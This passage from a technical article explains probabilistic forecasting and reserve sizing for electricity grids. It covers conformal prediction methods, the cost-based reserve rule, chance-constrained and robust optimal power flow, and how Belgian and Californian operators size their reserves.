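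*A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) tests how well this split works for a Bayesian network, a variant of dropout and an ensemble of five networks. On a simulated curve, disagreement rose with all three methods outside the stretch used for training, though by different amounts. On data from a real wind turbine, disagreement was lower at wind speeds of 2 to 11 metres per second, where most of the data lay. On British wind data, it fell as the training set grew, as expected from theory.

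Other results are less encouraging. The estimate of noise also fell as the training set grew, although more data should not reduce it. Networks trained on little data probably misclassified some of the uncertainty caused by limited data as noise. The team also stopped training early on the turbine data because fully trained networks tend to show uniformly low disagreement. Operators would normally use fully trained networks, so the warning signal could be much weaker in service. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the two estimates nearly always rose and fell together, with rank correlations of at least 0.78.

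An error that all the networks share does not show up as disagreement between them. If none of them has trained on a heatwave like that of June 2026, they may all extrapolate to the same wrong answer. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is safe, though strong disagreement is still a good reason for caution.

### A comparison on Belgian wind farms

Bruninx and colleagues compared four methods on all nine Belgian offshore wind farms, which together have over 2 GW of capacity. They trained the models on hourly data from 2021 to 2023 and tested day-ahead forecasts on 2024. The Gaussian process is a statistical method that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. Treeffuser uses gradient-boosted trees to draw samples from a learned distribution. Conformalized quantile regression adds a correction, explained below, to quantile regression. The errors are averages over the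 nine farms, as a share of capacity.

| Method | Assumed shape | Average error of point forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Bell curve | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| NGBoost | Bell curve | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | None | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Treeffuser | None | 8.0% | 5.6% |

The differences are modest overall but large when the forecast wind is too light to start the turbines. In those hours, the CRPS was 0.6% of capacity for Treeffuser and 0.7% for conformalized quantile regression, compared with 1.4% for NGBoost and 3.0% for the Gaussian process. The first two methods don't assume a bell curve, and avoiding that assumption matters more than the choice between them.

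The comparison is a poor guide to forecasting in storms. It uses only quantiles from 5% to 95%, and there were too few observations at the wind speeds where turbines shut down for safety, so the breakdown by wind speed leaves those speeds out. Such shutdowns cause some of the largest day-ahead errors.

Judging a model on its training data is risky. With its default settings, Treeffuser had a CRPS of 1.8% on the training data but 6.0% on the 2024 data, so an operator who set reserve from the training errors would hold far too little.

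### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring errors on data held back from training. It works with any forecasting model and has four steps:

1. Divide the past data into two parts and train the model on one of them.
2. Forecast each outcome $y_i$ in the held-out part and record the size of the error, $r_i=|y_i-\hat y_i|$.
3. Sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $\hat q$.
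4. For each new forecast $\hat y$, give the interval from $\hat y-\hat q$ to $\hat y+\hat q$.

With 999 held-out errors and a 95% target, the rank is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1,640 MW and the new forecast is 25,000 MW, the interval runs from 23,360 to 26,640 MW.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every order in which the errors could have arrived is equally likely. Add the error of the new forecast to the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. In that case it is no larger than $\hat q$ and the outcome falls inside the interval. In general, if no two errors are equal,

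$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(y_{\text{new}}\in[\hat y-\hat q,\;\hat y+\hat q]\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of errors the forecaster might have held out. For any one set of 999 independent errors, the true coverage will usually be between 93.6% and 96.3%. Errors in neighbouring half-hours tend to be similar, so coverage varies more between real sets of 999, each about three weeks of data.

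An operator interested only in upward reserve can rank the signed errors (outcome minus forecast) from smallest to largest and use the 990th of 999 as the 99% quantile. Very high targets need much more data. At 99.9%, the rank is 999, so the largest error sets the reserve. Any higher target would need a 1,000th error, so the method cannot give a finite answer.

### Letting the width vary

Plain split conformal prediction gives calm and stormy evenings the same width. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts with a lower quantile $l(x)$ and an upper quantile $u(x)$ from a quantile regression model, which already vary with the conditions $x$. It then gives each held-out outcome a score:

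$$s_i=\max\{\,l(x_i)-y_i,\;\;y_i-u(x_i)\,\}.$$

The score is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. The forecaster picks the score $\hat s$ with the same rank as before and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If $\hat s$ is 150 MW, an interval of 24,300–25,700 MW on a settled evening becomes 24,150–25,850 MW, and one of 23,000–27,000 MW on a changeable evening becomes 22,850–27,150 MW. If $\hat s$ is negative, the intervals shrink. The guarantee is the same as for split conformal prediction.

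Another option is to divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before ranking. Georgiou and colleagues did this for an ensemble that predicts how much demand a simulated grid would lose in a cascading failure, where one outage triggers others. Their intervals had an average width of 0.19 of total demand, compared with 0.31 for fixed-width intervals around equally accurate forecasts, and coverage was about 95% for both. Their intervals were nearly three times as wide when the grid was fully loaded as at 60% of peak load.

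CQR adds the same correction in all conditions, so it can restore average coverage and still fail in the hours that matter. In the British price study, Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that conformal correction returned average coverage to its target but raised coverage of prices above £200 to only 19%. Combining the network's forecasts with those of the forest and a linear model raised it to 65% without widening the intervals on average. The forest and linear model added information about when spikes were likely, which the correction could not provide.

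### When past errors stop being a guide

Power systems often violate exchangeability because conditions change, which statisticians call distribution shift. Three weeks of forecast errors from a calm June are a poor guide to the errors during November gales. Using a full year of errors works better on average, but the intervals may still be too wide in summer and too narrow in winter. *EnergyMamba* (2026), which forecasts energy consumption, identifies both seasons and abnormal events as causes of distribution shift.

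New solar capacity makes forecast errors larger. If capacity grows by 30% and the errors grow in proportion, intervals that used to miss 5% of outcomes will miss about 13%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

A large new load can make demand forecasts too low on average. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 800 MW and a group of data centres starts to draw 500 MW that the model does not include. Demand will then exceed the upper end of a 95% interval about 9% of the time instead of 2.5%, and fall below the lower end only about 0.5% of the time. Adding the new load to the forecast would correct this bias. Widening the interval would restore its coverage, but the forecast would still be 500 MW too low on average.

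Forecasters can keep coverage closer to its target by giving more weight to past hours that resemble the present one. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) justifies this with a known theoretical limit on how far coverage can fall below its target. The limit is a weighted average of the differences between past and present error distributions, so giving the most similar hours the most weight lowers it. The paper's method for solar power, CACP, measures similarity using recent output, time of day, season and the weather forecast. It needs records that contain enough similar hours.

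### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. Their method watches for misses and adjusts the intervals after each outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate used to choose the interval at time $t$. If $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

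The step size $\gamma$ controls how quickly the intervals change. If $\alpha=0.05$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t to 0.0405 and a hit raises it to 0.0505. With 999 held-out errors, one miss moves the width from the 950th smallest error to the 960th. It then takes 19 hits to cancel the miss, and 95% coverage means 19 hits for every miss.

Six misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero. The method then gives infinitely wide intervals, which cannot miss, for 14 forecasts until $\alpha_t$ is back at zero. An operator could replace the infinite interval with the full physically possible range, but that would help little in choosing a reserve level.

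The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma\,T}.$$

Because $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. With the settings above, the miss rate differs from 5% by at most $96/T$, or 0.55 percentage points after a year of half-hourly forecasts. The limit on excess misses is tighter, as the total number of misses can never exceed 5% of the forecasts so far by more than six. These limits hold for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not.

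But the method reacts only after a miss, and its guarantee concerns the average over a long period. All six half-hourly forecasts in a three-hour storm could miss without violating the guarantee. Calm weather before the storm makes such misses more likely, because the intervals narrow until they miss 5% of calm half-hours. If $\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.15 when the storm arrives, the forecasts could miss 16 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite.

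Day-ahead forecasts delay feedback, since the operator issues forecasts for all 48 half-hours before knowing the outcome of any of them. Researchers have developed versions of sequential conformal methods for forecasts several steps ahead (*conformalForecast*, 2026). The cited software package applies sequential conformal methods to the price forecasts of Australia's market operator.

A larger step size lets the intervals adapt faster but makes their widths less stable, while a very small one gives almost the same intervals as a method that never adapts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. In a test on stock-market volatility, their method kept coverage near its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed intervals for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not.

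### Tests on solar and demand data

Moradi and colleagues tested several of these methods on day-ahead solar forecasts for 1,149 sites in three American grids: ERCOT in Texas, SPP in the central plains and MISO. They used the first two months of 2019 for initial calibration, then updated the corrections daily for the rest of the year. The table gives the average coverage of 90% intervals during daylight. The CACP figures are for the version that gives smoothly decreasing weight to less similar past hours.

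| Grid | Sites | Uncorrected | CQR | Adaptive | CACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 226 | 47.9% | 90.1% | 72.8% | 89.8% |
| SPP | 172 | 58.8% | 89.3% | 79.6% | 90.4% |
| MISO | 751 | 71.2% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 90.4% |

Fewer than half the outcomes in Texas (ERCOT) fell inside the uncorrected forecasts' 90% intervals. Plain CQR corrected nearly all of the miscalibration. CACP reached similar coverage with intervals 14% narrower in SPP, 10% narrower in MISO and 4% narrower in ERCOT. The gain may have been smaller in ERCOT because the team had no weather forecasts for the sites there.

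The poor result for adaptive conformal inference is puzzling. Moradi and colleagues tried only step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.001, well below the 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used. With such small steps, the method should give much the same intervals as CQR, yet its coverage was far lower, so the cause may be how the team set up the method. The long-run guarantee would not have helped much either, because with a step of 0.0001 and a 10% target miss rate, it allows about 1,000 excess misses.

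*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, using about six weeks of data from 1996. Coverage varied little, from 92.7% to 95.0%, but the longest run of misses ranged from one half-hour to seven. That difference matters to an operator, because seven misses in a row mean three and a half hours of demand outside the stated range. One method descended from adaptive conformal inference had a typical width close to the others but an infinite average width, because it gave at least one infinite interval. The method with the shortest run of misses adjusts the width directly after each outcome, rather than through a miss rate. The data predate the spread of rooftop solar, so they are an easier test than a modern grid would provide.

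## Turning an uncertainty estimate into reserves and operating limits

The earlier examples took the accepted risk of a shortfall as given. A system operator can also derive this level of risk from the costs of reserve and of a shortfall.

### The value of one more megawatt

Let $X$ be the amount by which net demand exceeds its forecast in a given hour, and let $R$ be the upward reserve held. Suppose that each megawatt of reserve costs $c$ for the hour and each megawatt-hour (MWh) of shortfall costs $v$. The expected cost is

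$$K(R)=cR+v\,E\big[\max(X-R,\,0)\big].$$

One more megawatt of reserve adds $c$ to the cost. It helps only if $X$ turns out larger than $R$, in which case it avoids one MWh of shortfall, so the expected saving is $v\,P(X>R)$. This saving shrinks as the reserve grows, and the total cost is lowest where the saving equals the cost of the extra megawatt:

$$P(X>R^*)=\frac{c}{v}.$$

In an example with invented figures, $c$ is £10, $v$ is £6,000 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 MW. Then $c/v$ is 1/600, or 0.17%, so the operator should hold the 99.83% quantile of the error, about 1,470 MW. At 1,000 MW of reserve, one more megawatt saves nearly £140 on average, well above its £10 cost. At 1,500 MW, it saves only about £8, which is less than it costs. If reserve becomes more expensive as the operator buys more, $c$ is the cost of the last megawatt.

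Apart from a term that the operator cannot influence, the cost in each hour equals $v$ times the pinball loss described earlier, taken at level $1-c/v$. Multiplying the difference between two forecasting models' pinball losses at that level by $v$ therefore gives the difference in their cost.

The cost of a shortfall is much harder to estimate than the cost of reserve, because it averages over very different outcomes, from a brief purchase of expensive energy to disconnecting customers. A rough estimate is often enough. Doubling $v$ to £12,000 raises the best reserve level by only 7%, to about 1,570 MW. The increase is this small because the bell curve has a thin tail, and $v$ matters more if extreme errors are common.

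Many operators choose a probability directly, which implies a ratio between the cost of a shortfall and the cost of holding reserve. According to *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Roald and Andersson, 2017), Swissgrid buys enough reserve to keep the probability of running short to at most 0.1%. This is the cheapest policy if a MWh of shortfall costs a thousand times as much as holding a megawatt of reserve for an hour. The Nordic operators instead justify their choice by its effects. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* (2026) adopts a 99.5% threshold for sizing regional reserves because covering 100% of past cases would let a few outliers inflate the reserve, while thresholds of 99% or less consistently threatened security limits.

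### What a miscalibrated estimate costs

The rule gives the right answer only if the quantile is correct. The table continues the example with a true standard deviation of 500 MW, from which the model's estimate may differ. Costs are hourly and rounded.

| Stated standard deviation | Reserve held | Share of hours with a shortfall | Cost of reserve | Expected cost of shortfalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
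| 400 MW | 1,170 MW | 0.94% | £11,740 | £9,530 | £21,270 |
| 500 MW (correct) | 1,470 MW | 0.17% | £14,680 | £1,440 | £16,110 |
| 600 MW | 1,760 MW | 0.02% | £17,610 | £160 | £17,770 |

If a model estimates the error at 400 MW when it is really 500 MW, the operator spends about £2,900 an hour less on reserve. But shortfalls rise from 15 to about 83 hours a year, and the total cost rises by nearly a third. Overstating the error by 100 MW raises the total cost by only a tenth. When shortfalls cost far more than reserve, an operator unsure of a model's calibration should therefore favour wider distributions.

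The rule can also be used to calculate how much a lack of sharpness costs. For the settled and changeable evenings from the first section, with standard deviations of 500 and 1,200 MW, the rule gives reserves of about 1,470 and 3,520 MW. An operator who could not tell the evenings apart would minimise the average cost by holding about 3,260 MW on both. At the same prices, telling them apart cuts the average cost by 24%, from about £36,200 to £27,400 an hour.

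### Chance constraints on lines and generators

Forecast errors also change the flows on power lines. If an operator schedules a line to its limit and errors in both directions are equally likely, the line will be overloaded half the time.

Operators schedule generation with a calculation called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest output for each generator that meets demand and keeps lines, generators and voltages within their limits. In the chance-constrained version, each limit has to hold with at least a stated probability. For a line with scheduled flow $f$ and limit $f^{\max}$, the constraint is

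$$P\Big(f+\sum_i g_i\,\omega_i\le f^{\max}\Big)\ge 1-\epsilon .$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the forecast error at location $i$, and $g_i$ is the change in the line's flow for each megawatt of that error, after other generators adjust to balance it. The operator accepts a probability $\epsilon$ of an overload.

An ordinary optimisation program cannot handle this probability directly, but it can handle an equivalent limit on the scheduled flow:

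$$f\le f^{\max}-\lambda ,$$

where the safety margin $\lambda$ is the $1-\epsilon$ quantile of the flow error $\sum_i g_i\omega_i$. If a 100 MW line has a flow error with a 95% quantile of 8 MW, the operator can schedule up to 92 MW on it.

The margin, like the total reserve for several farms, depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose two wind farms affect the line. The first has an error with a standard deviation of 20 MW, a fifth of which reaches the line, contributing 4 MW. The second has a standard deviation of 30 MW, a tenth of which reaches the line, contributing 3 MW. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the flow error has a standard deviation of 5 MW and the 95% margin is 1.645 × 5, or about 8 MW. If the errors rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 7 MW and the margin is 11.5 MW. If the second farm instead pushes power along the line in the opposite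 direction, errors that rise and fall together nearly cancel, and a margin of 1.6 MW is enough. Roald and Andersson name the lack of data on correlations as one of the main obstacles to using the method.

Generators get margins in the same way. Suppose each generator covers a fixed share of the total forecast error, and its reserve must cover that share with probability $1-\epsilon$. These reserves add up to the $1-\epsilon$ quantile of the total error. The reserve rule is therefore a chance constraint with $\epsilon=c/v$.

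The consequences of reaching a limit depend on the kind of limit. A generator cannot produce more than its maximum, so once it gets there, automatic control leaves the system unbalanced and someone has to intervene. A line can carry too much current for a while, so the operator may tolerate a small overload or change the schedule to remove it. Roald and Andersson suggest reading $\epsilon$ as the probability that the operator has to take extra action in real time.

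The constraint restricts how often a line exceeds its limit but not by how much, so an overload of 1 MW counts the same as one of 50 MW. The $c/v$ rule handles size better because it assigns a cost to every MWh of shortfall. In simulations by Roald and Andersson, lowering the allowed probability of an overload generally made overloads smaller as well as rarer, but not in every case.

### One limit at a time, or all of them together

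A single chance constraint covers one line or generator, while a joint chance constraint requires all the limits to hold at once with a stated probability. If 100 limits are each violated 1% of the time, at least one is violated 63% of the time when the violations are independent, but only 1% of the time when they all occur in the same hours.

The simplest way to guarantee a joint probability is to divide the allowed risk equally among the limits. To keep the chance of any failure among 100 limits below 5%, the operator allows each one a 0.05% chance of failure. If errors follow a bell curve, this doubles every margin compared with allowing 5% for each limit. This is usually more than necessary, since few lines run close to their limits and failures often coincide.

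Roald and Andersson's results suggest that single constraints often control the joint risk well enough. They allowed each limit a 1% risk of violation on a 24-node test grid, then checked the schedule against 5,000 error samples rescaled from Austrian grid records. The most frequently violated limit was violated in 1.4% of cases, and at least one limit was violated in 7.4%. They also tried a joint constraint with an allowed risk of 10%, enforced by requiring the schedule to work for 2,465 sampled outcomes. That schedule violated at least one limit in only 0.7% of cases, but it cost 3.3% more than the one with single constraints.

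*Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (Lubin, Dvorkin and Roald, 2018) notes that single constraints have the practical advantage of showing the operator which lines or areas carry the most risk. A joint constraint has the advantage of describing the security of the whole system with one number.

### What the margins cost in simulations

Roald and Andersson compared the cost of chance-constrained schedules with that of schedules that ignore uncertainty. With a 1% risk of violating each limit, costs rose by about 2% on three test grids of 118 to 2,383 nodes. On a 24-node grid, they rose by 7.7% with one solver and about 9% with another. Also optimizing how generators share the response to errors cut the increase on the 24-node grid to 3.2%, but this calculation did not finish within 13 hours on the 118-node grid.

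Lubin and colleagues measured how cost depends on the accepted risk in a 118-node grid that gets 28% of its power from wind. They compared their schedules with a deterministic one that holds enough total reserve but ignores how using it affects the lines. Accepting a 5% risk of violating each generator and voltage limit, and two and a half times that for lines, raised the scheduled cost by 1.1%. The increase was 5% at a risk of 0.05% and 11% at a risk of 0.01%.

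The total reserve can be correct but assigned to the wrong generators. The deterministic schedule needed generators to exceed their maximum output by an average of 6 to 8 MW, depending on how they shared the response. The average excess fell to about 2 MW at the 5% setting and 0.4 MW at 1%.

One power line exceeded its limit in every simulated case at three of the eight risk settings, even though the team had drawn the forecast errors from the same distribution that the schedule assumed. The overloads occurred because the method's linear approximation of the network consistently underestimated the power entering the grid at one end of the line. Lowering the line's limit by 10% moved the overloads to a nearby line, where they were less frequent. Even a perfectly calibrated wind power forecast can therefore lead to badly wrong estimates of line flows.

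### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation replaces probabilities with an uncertainty set $U$, which is a list or region of outcomes, and requires the schedule to work for every outcome in it. For the line above, this means

$$f+\max_{\omega\in U}\sum_i g_i\,\omega_i\le f^{\max}.$$

The margin is now the worst flow error anywhere in the set. A larger set makes the schedule safer and more expensive, and the set's shape also matters. The next table is for the earlier line with two independent wind farms. The box has a separate range for each farm, as described earlier, and the ellipse leaves out the box's corners.

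| Requirement | Margin on the line | Chance of an overload |
|---|---|---|
| The line stays within its limit with 95% probability | 8.2 MW | 5% |
| The schedule works for an ellipse containing 95% of outcomes | 12.2 MW | 0.7% |
| The schedule works for a box containing 95% of outcomes | 15.7 MW | 0.09% |

Both sets have exactly the stated coverage, but the line would overload in far fewer than 5% of outcomes. This is because many outcomes outside each set don't overload the line, such as when both farms produce far less than expected. An ellipse with the same 8.2 MW margin as the chance constraint would contain only 74% of outcomes.

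This excess protection grows with the number of uncertain quantities. For ten wind farms, an ellipsoid with 95% coverage extends 4.3 standard deviations in every direction. If the operator scheduled power flows so that a line could withstand every outcome in the ellipsoid, the line would overload in about one in 100,000 cases. An operator who wanted 95% reliability would be paying for much more reliability than that. Stratigakos and colleagues avoid this excess by using decision-calibrated sets.

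Operators can also reduce the cost by leaving some decisions until the outcome is known. In adaptive robust optimisation, the first-stage schedule need only leave a workable response to each outcome in the uncertainty set. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Data-Driven Uncertainty for Enhancing Distribution System Resilience* (Chen, Zhu and Sioshansi, 2025) applies this method to storm preparation. The program chooses which regions to protect before the storm and where to send repair crews after the outages, assuming the worst pattern of outages in the set. Conformal prediction defines the set by giving a range for the number of outages in each region and another for the total. The range for the total rules out every region having its worst outage at once. The sets brought less benefit when the data were noisy, because the ranges widened.

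*Unifying Chance-Constrained and Robust Optimal Power Flow for Resilient Network Operations* (Porras, Roald and colleagues, 2023) compares robust scheduling, chance-constrained scheduling and a combination of the two on a 118-node grid with 25 wind farms. The robust schedule had to withstand all 1,000 sampled outcomes with automatic control alone, which is equivalent to a joint chance constraint with zero allowed risk. The chance-constrained schedule was allowed to fail in 5% of the samples. The combined schedule could use manual changes to generators in 5% of the samples, but had to withstand all 1,000. The team then tested each schedule on 100,000 new outcomes.

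| Schedule | Expected cost | Outcomes that neither automatic nor manual control could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | €73,650 | 0.28% |
| Chance-constrained, 5% | €53,040 | 5.71% |
| Combined | €60,150 | 0.29% |

The combined schedule was as secure as the robust one and cost 18% less. The pure chance-constrained schedule cost even less, but the optimisation did not require any reserve for the outcomes it was allowed to ignore, so manual control could rescue hardly any of them. The robust schedule failed occasionally because its guarantee covers only the sampled outcomes. The cost differences are probably larger than on a typical grid, since Porras and colleagues chose a hard case in which only six generators could provide reserve, three cheap and three expensive.

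### How Belgium sizes its reserves

Most operators who use probabilities apply them to the total reserve and leave the rest of the schedule deterministic. An early example is Belgium's system operator, Elia, which proposed recalculating daily how much manually activated reserve to buy in *Public consultation on the LFC block operational agreement and the LFC Means* (2019).

Elia (2023) calculates the total reserve needed by combining forecast errors with modelled sudden outages of power stations and of Nemo Link, the cable between Belgium and Britain. It then divides this total between automatic and manual reserve and deducts what it can share with other operators before deciding how much to buy.

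Reserve calculations combine forecast errors and outages because their effect on the requirement depends strongly on the chosen reliability. Suppose, as an invented example, that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 200 MW and there is a 0.5% chance that a 1,000 MW source is out of action. To have enough reserve 99% of the time, the operator needs about 515 MW, only 50 MW more than for forecast errors alone. At 99.9%, the operator needs about 1,170 MW, compared with 620 MW for forecast errors alone, because the chance of an outage exceeds the 0.1% chance of shortfall allowed. A small change in the accepted risk of shortfall can therefore affect the requirement more than a large improvement in the forecast.

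Elia (2023) proposed extending daily probabilistic sizing to automatic reserve, with a feedback loop in the calculation. The sizing of both reserves remains part of the operating agreement that Elia (2024) put forward in December 2024 after approval by the national energy regulator.

Sizing the reserve does not ensure that anyone can supply it. Elia's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) forecasts gaps in downward flexibility in spring and summer, typically at weekends with low demand, little wind and strong sunshine. Solar output then exceeds what the country can use, and few other plants are running that could reduce their output. Elia plans to rely on last-resort measures to close these gaps.

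### California's imbalance reserves

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) introduced a similar reserve, called imbalance reserve, on 1 May 2026, when it extended its day-ahead market to two areas served by the utility PacifiCorp. Imbalance reserve covers the difference between net demand in the day-ahead market and in real time. CAISO sets the requirement at a percentile of this difference and buys both upward and downward reserve.

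CAISO and its market monitor debated the percentile before the launch. CAISO chose to start at the 90th percentile instead of the 97.5th. In March, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (2026) supported a lower requirement, partly because there are other ways to cover the same uncertainty. In early April, the department (2026) doubted that moving to the 90th percentile would reduce the requirement by much. By the end of the month, in *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026), it accepted that the change made a significant difference but warned that the reserve might still cost more than it was worth. One respondent in CAISO's *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026) argued that the original framework was better for reliability and for pricing uncertainty transparently.

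The $c/v$ rule helps explain the disagreement. Suppose reserve costs $5 per megawatt for an hour and a requirement set at the 90th percentile leaves the system short in a tenth of hours. That requirement is right if a MWh of shortfall costs $50, and the 97.5th percentile is right if it costs $200. Energy in CAISO's markets averaged $26 to $28 per MWh from May to July. So the 90th percentile makes sense if a shortfall usually means buying replacement energy at about twice the normal price, and a higher percentile makes sense if shortfalls often have worse consequences.

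Early prices for imbalance reserves were low, at less than $5 in most hours, according to the *Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026). The reserves cost about $10.6 million in total from May to July, three-quarters of it for upward reserve. Requirements were highest around sunrise and sunset, when solar output changes fastest. Gas plants supplied 58% of the upward reserve, while wind and solar farms supplied three-quarters of the downward reserve.

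The clearest change was that operators overrode the market less often. CAISO's staff can manually raise the amount of capacity procured after the day-ahead market if they are worried about forecast errors. These adjustments averaged 835 MW in July 2025 and 125 MW in July 2026. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) counts 452 hours with adjustments in July 2025 and 139 in July 2026, and attributes the drop to both the new reserves and the sharing of resources across the larger market.

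CAISO introduced both changes on the same day and the weather differed between the two summers, so the figures can't be used to isolate the effect of either change. They also don't show a saving. CAISO procured slightly more upward capacity on average in the step where operators make adjustments (1,550 MW, compared with 1,470 MW the year before), and the imbalance reserves are an additional purchase. The results show that a published percentile has replaced much of the staff's hour-by-hour judgement, but they don't show whether that percentile is calibrated.

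### Why many operators keep deterministic schedules

The standard rule for running a transmission grid, called N-1, requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, such as a line or a power station. The rule uses no probabilities. The operator makes a schedule from the point forecast, simulates each loss in turn and changes the schedule if any of them causes an overload.

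Speed is one reason to keep this approach. Day-ahead markets have to publish their results on time, and even deterministic calculations can run late. CAISO published its results before one o'clock on only 53% of days in July 2026, and it mostly missed that time when demand was high and the calculation more complex. Simulating every loss for many possible forecast errors multiplies the work. Roald and Andersson show that the optimisation itself can stay deterministic. Their program solves an ordinary schedule, calculates the margins for that schedule, tightens the limits and solves again until the margins stop changing. This took four or five rounds on each test grid, and 32 seconds for a model of the Polish grid with 941 uncertain loads, but none of these tests included the N-1 rule.

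Deterministic rules are also easier to audit. After an incident, a regulator can check whether the operator simulated the loss of a particular line. Checking a stated probability of 1% requires the forecasting model, its data and a long record of outcomes. Advocates of probabilistic methods can answer that a fixed margin also carries an uncalculated risk of failure. According to Roald and Andersson, system operators find an acceptable probability of violation an intuitive and transparent way to choose a level of security. This supports probabilistic targets but does not make the models behind them easier to check.

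The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a large blackout. The $c/v$ rule assumes that every MWh of shortfall costs the same. But an overloaded line may disconnect and push its power onto other lines, which may then fail too, so the cost can grow much faster than the original error. Limiting only the overall probability of overload can make this worse. Suppose an operator accepts an overall risk of 1 in 10,000, and one line has the same chance of failing. A program that considered only the overall risk could leave the grid certain to overload if that line failed. Roald and Andersson warn of this effect and suggest that, without a good model of the consequences, a simple rule may be better, such as allowing twice the usual risk of overload after an outage.

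This objection applies more to replacing the N-1 rule than to adding a margin for forecast errors. N-1 checks protect against the loss of a component when the forecast is right, but they don't by themselves protect against a forecast error of several gigawatts. A prototype from the European research project UMBRELLA combined the two approaches by keeping the usual checks and tightening the limits with margins from simulated forecast errors. It calculated the margins only once, from an estimated schedule, so they carried no guarantee, but Roald and Andersson report that the margins made violations much less likely.

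## Calibrating to the decision instead of the forecast

A robust schedule has to work for every outcome in its uncertainty set, so it can break a limit only if the outcome falls outside the set. The chance of a broken limit is therefore

$$P(\text{limit broken})=P(\text{outside the set})\times P(\text{limit broken}\mid\text{outside the set}).$$

With 95% coverage, the first factor is 5%, so the risk cannot exceed 5%. Coverage is sufficient for a safe schedule but not necessary, because many outcomes outside the set do no harm. In the earlier example of a line and two wind farms, only about one in seven outcomes outside the 95% ellipse overloaded the line.

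*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) proposed using conformal prediction to build uncertainty sets with guaranteed coverage, and many later papers do the same. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) distinguishes this approach from two newer ones. One keeps the coverage guarantee but shapes the sets to make decisions cheaper, and the other drops the coverage target and controls how often the decision fails.

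### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction from coverage to other measures of failure. Let $\lambda$ be the size of the uncertainty set, or simply the amount of reserve, and let $\ell_i(\lambda)$ be the loss that this choice would have caused in past period $i$. The loss could be 1 if a limit was broken and 0 otherwise, or it could be the size of a shortfall. It must never exceed a known maximum $B$, and it must never rise as $\lambda$ grows. If the operator accepts an average loss of $\alpha$, the rule picks the smallest size that satisfies

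$$\frac{\ell_1(\lambda)+\dots+\ell_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The extra $B$ is the finite-sample correction. It treats the coming period as if it will bring the worst possible loss. If the past periods and the new one are exchangeable, and the largest available size keeps every loss at or below $\alpha$, the chosen size $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$E\big[\ell_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\le\alpha .$$

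To see why the guarantee holds, imagine an operator who already knew the new period's losses and chose the smallest size, $\lambda'$, that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ periods at or below $\alpha$. Each of those periods is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. A real operator has to assume the largest possible loss for the new period, and therefore chooses a size at least as large as $\lambda'$. A larger size never increases the loss, so the real operator's expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

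Suppose an operator has records of 199 past half-hours and accepts a 5% risk. The rule allows at most nine failures, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The counts below are invented.

| Size of the set | Outcomes outside the set | Schedules that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 58 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 9 |
| 2.0 | 17 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 0 |

If the loss counts outcomes outside the set, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction and gives a size of 2.5. The schedules would then break a limit only about 1% of the time, so the operator would pay for more reliability than they wanted. If the loss counts broken limits instead, the rule gives a size of 1.5.

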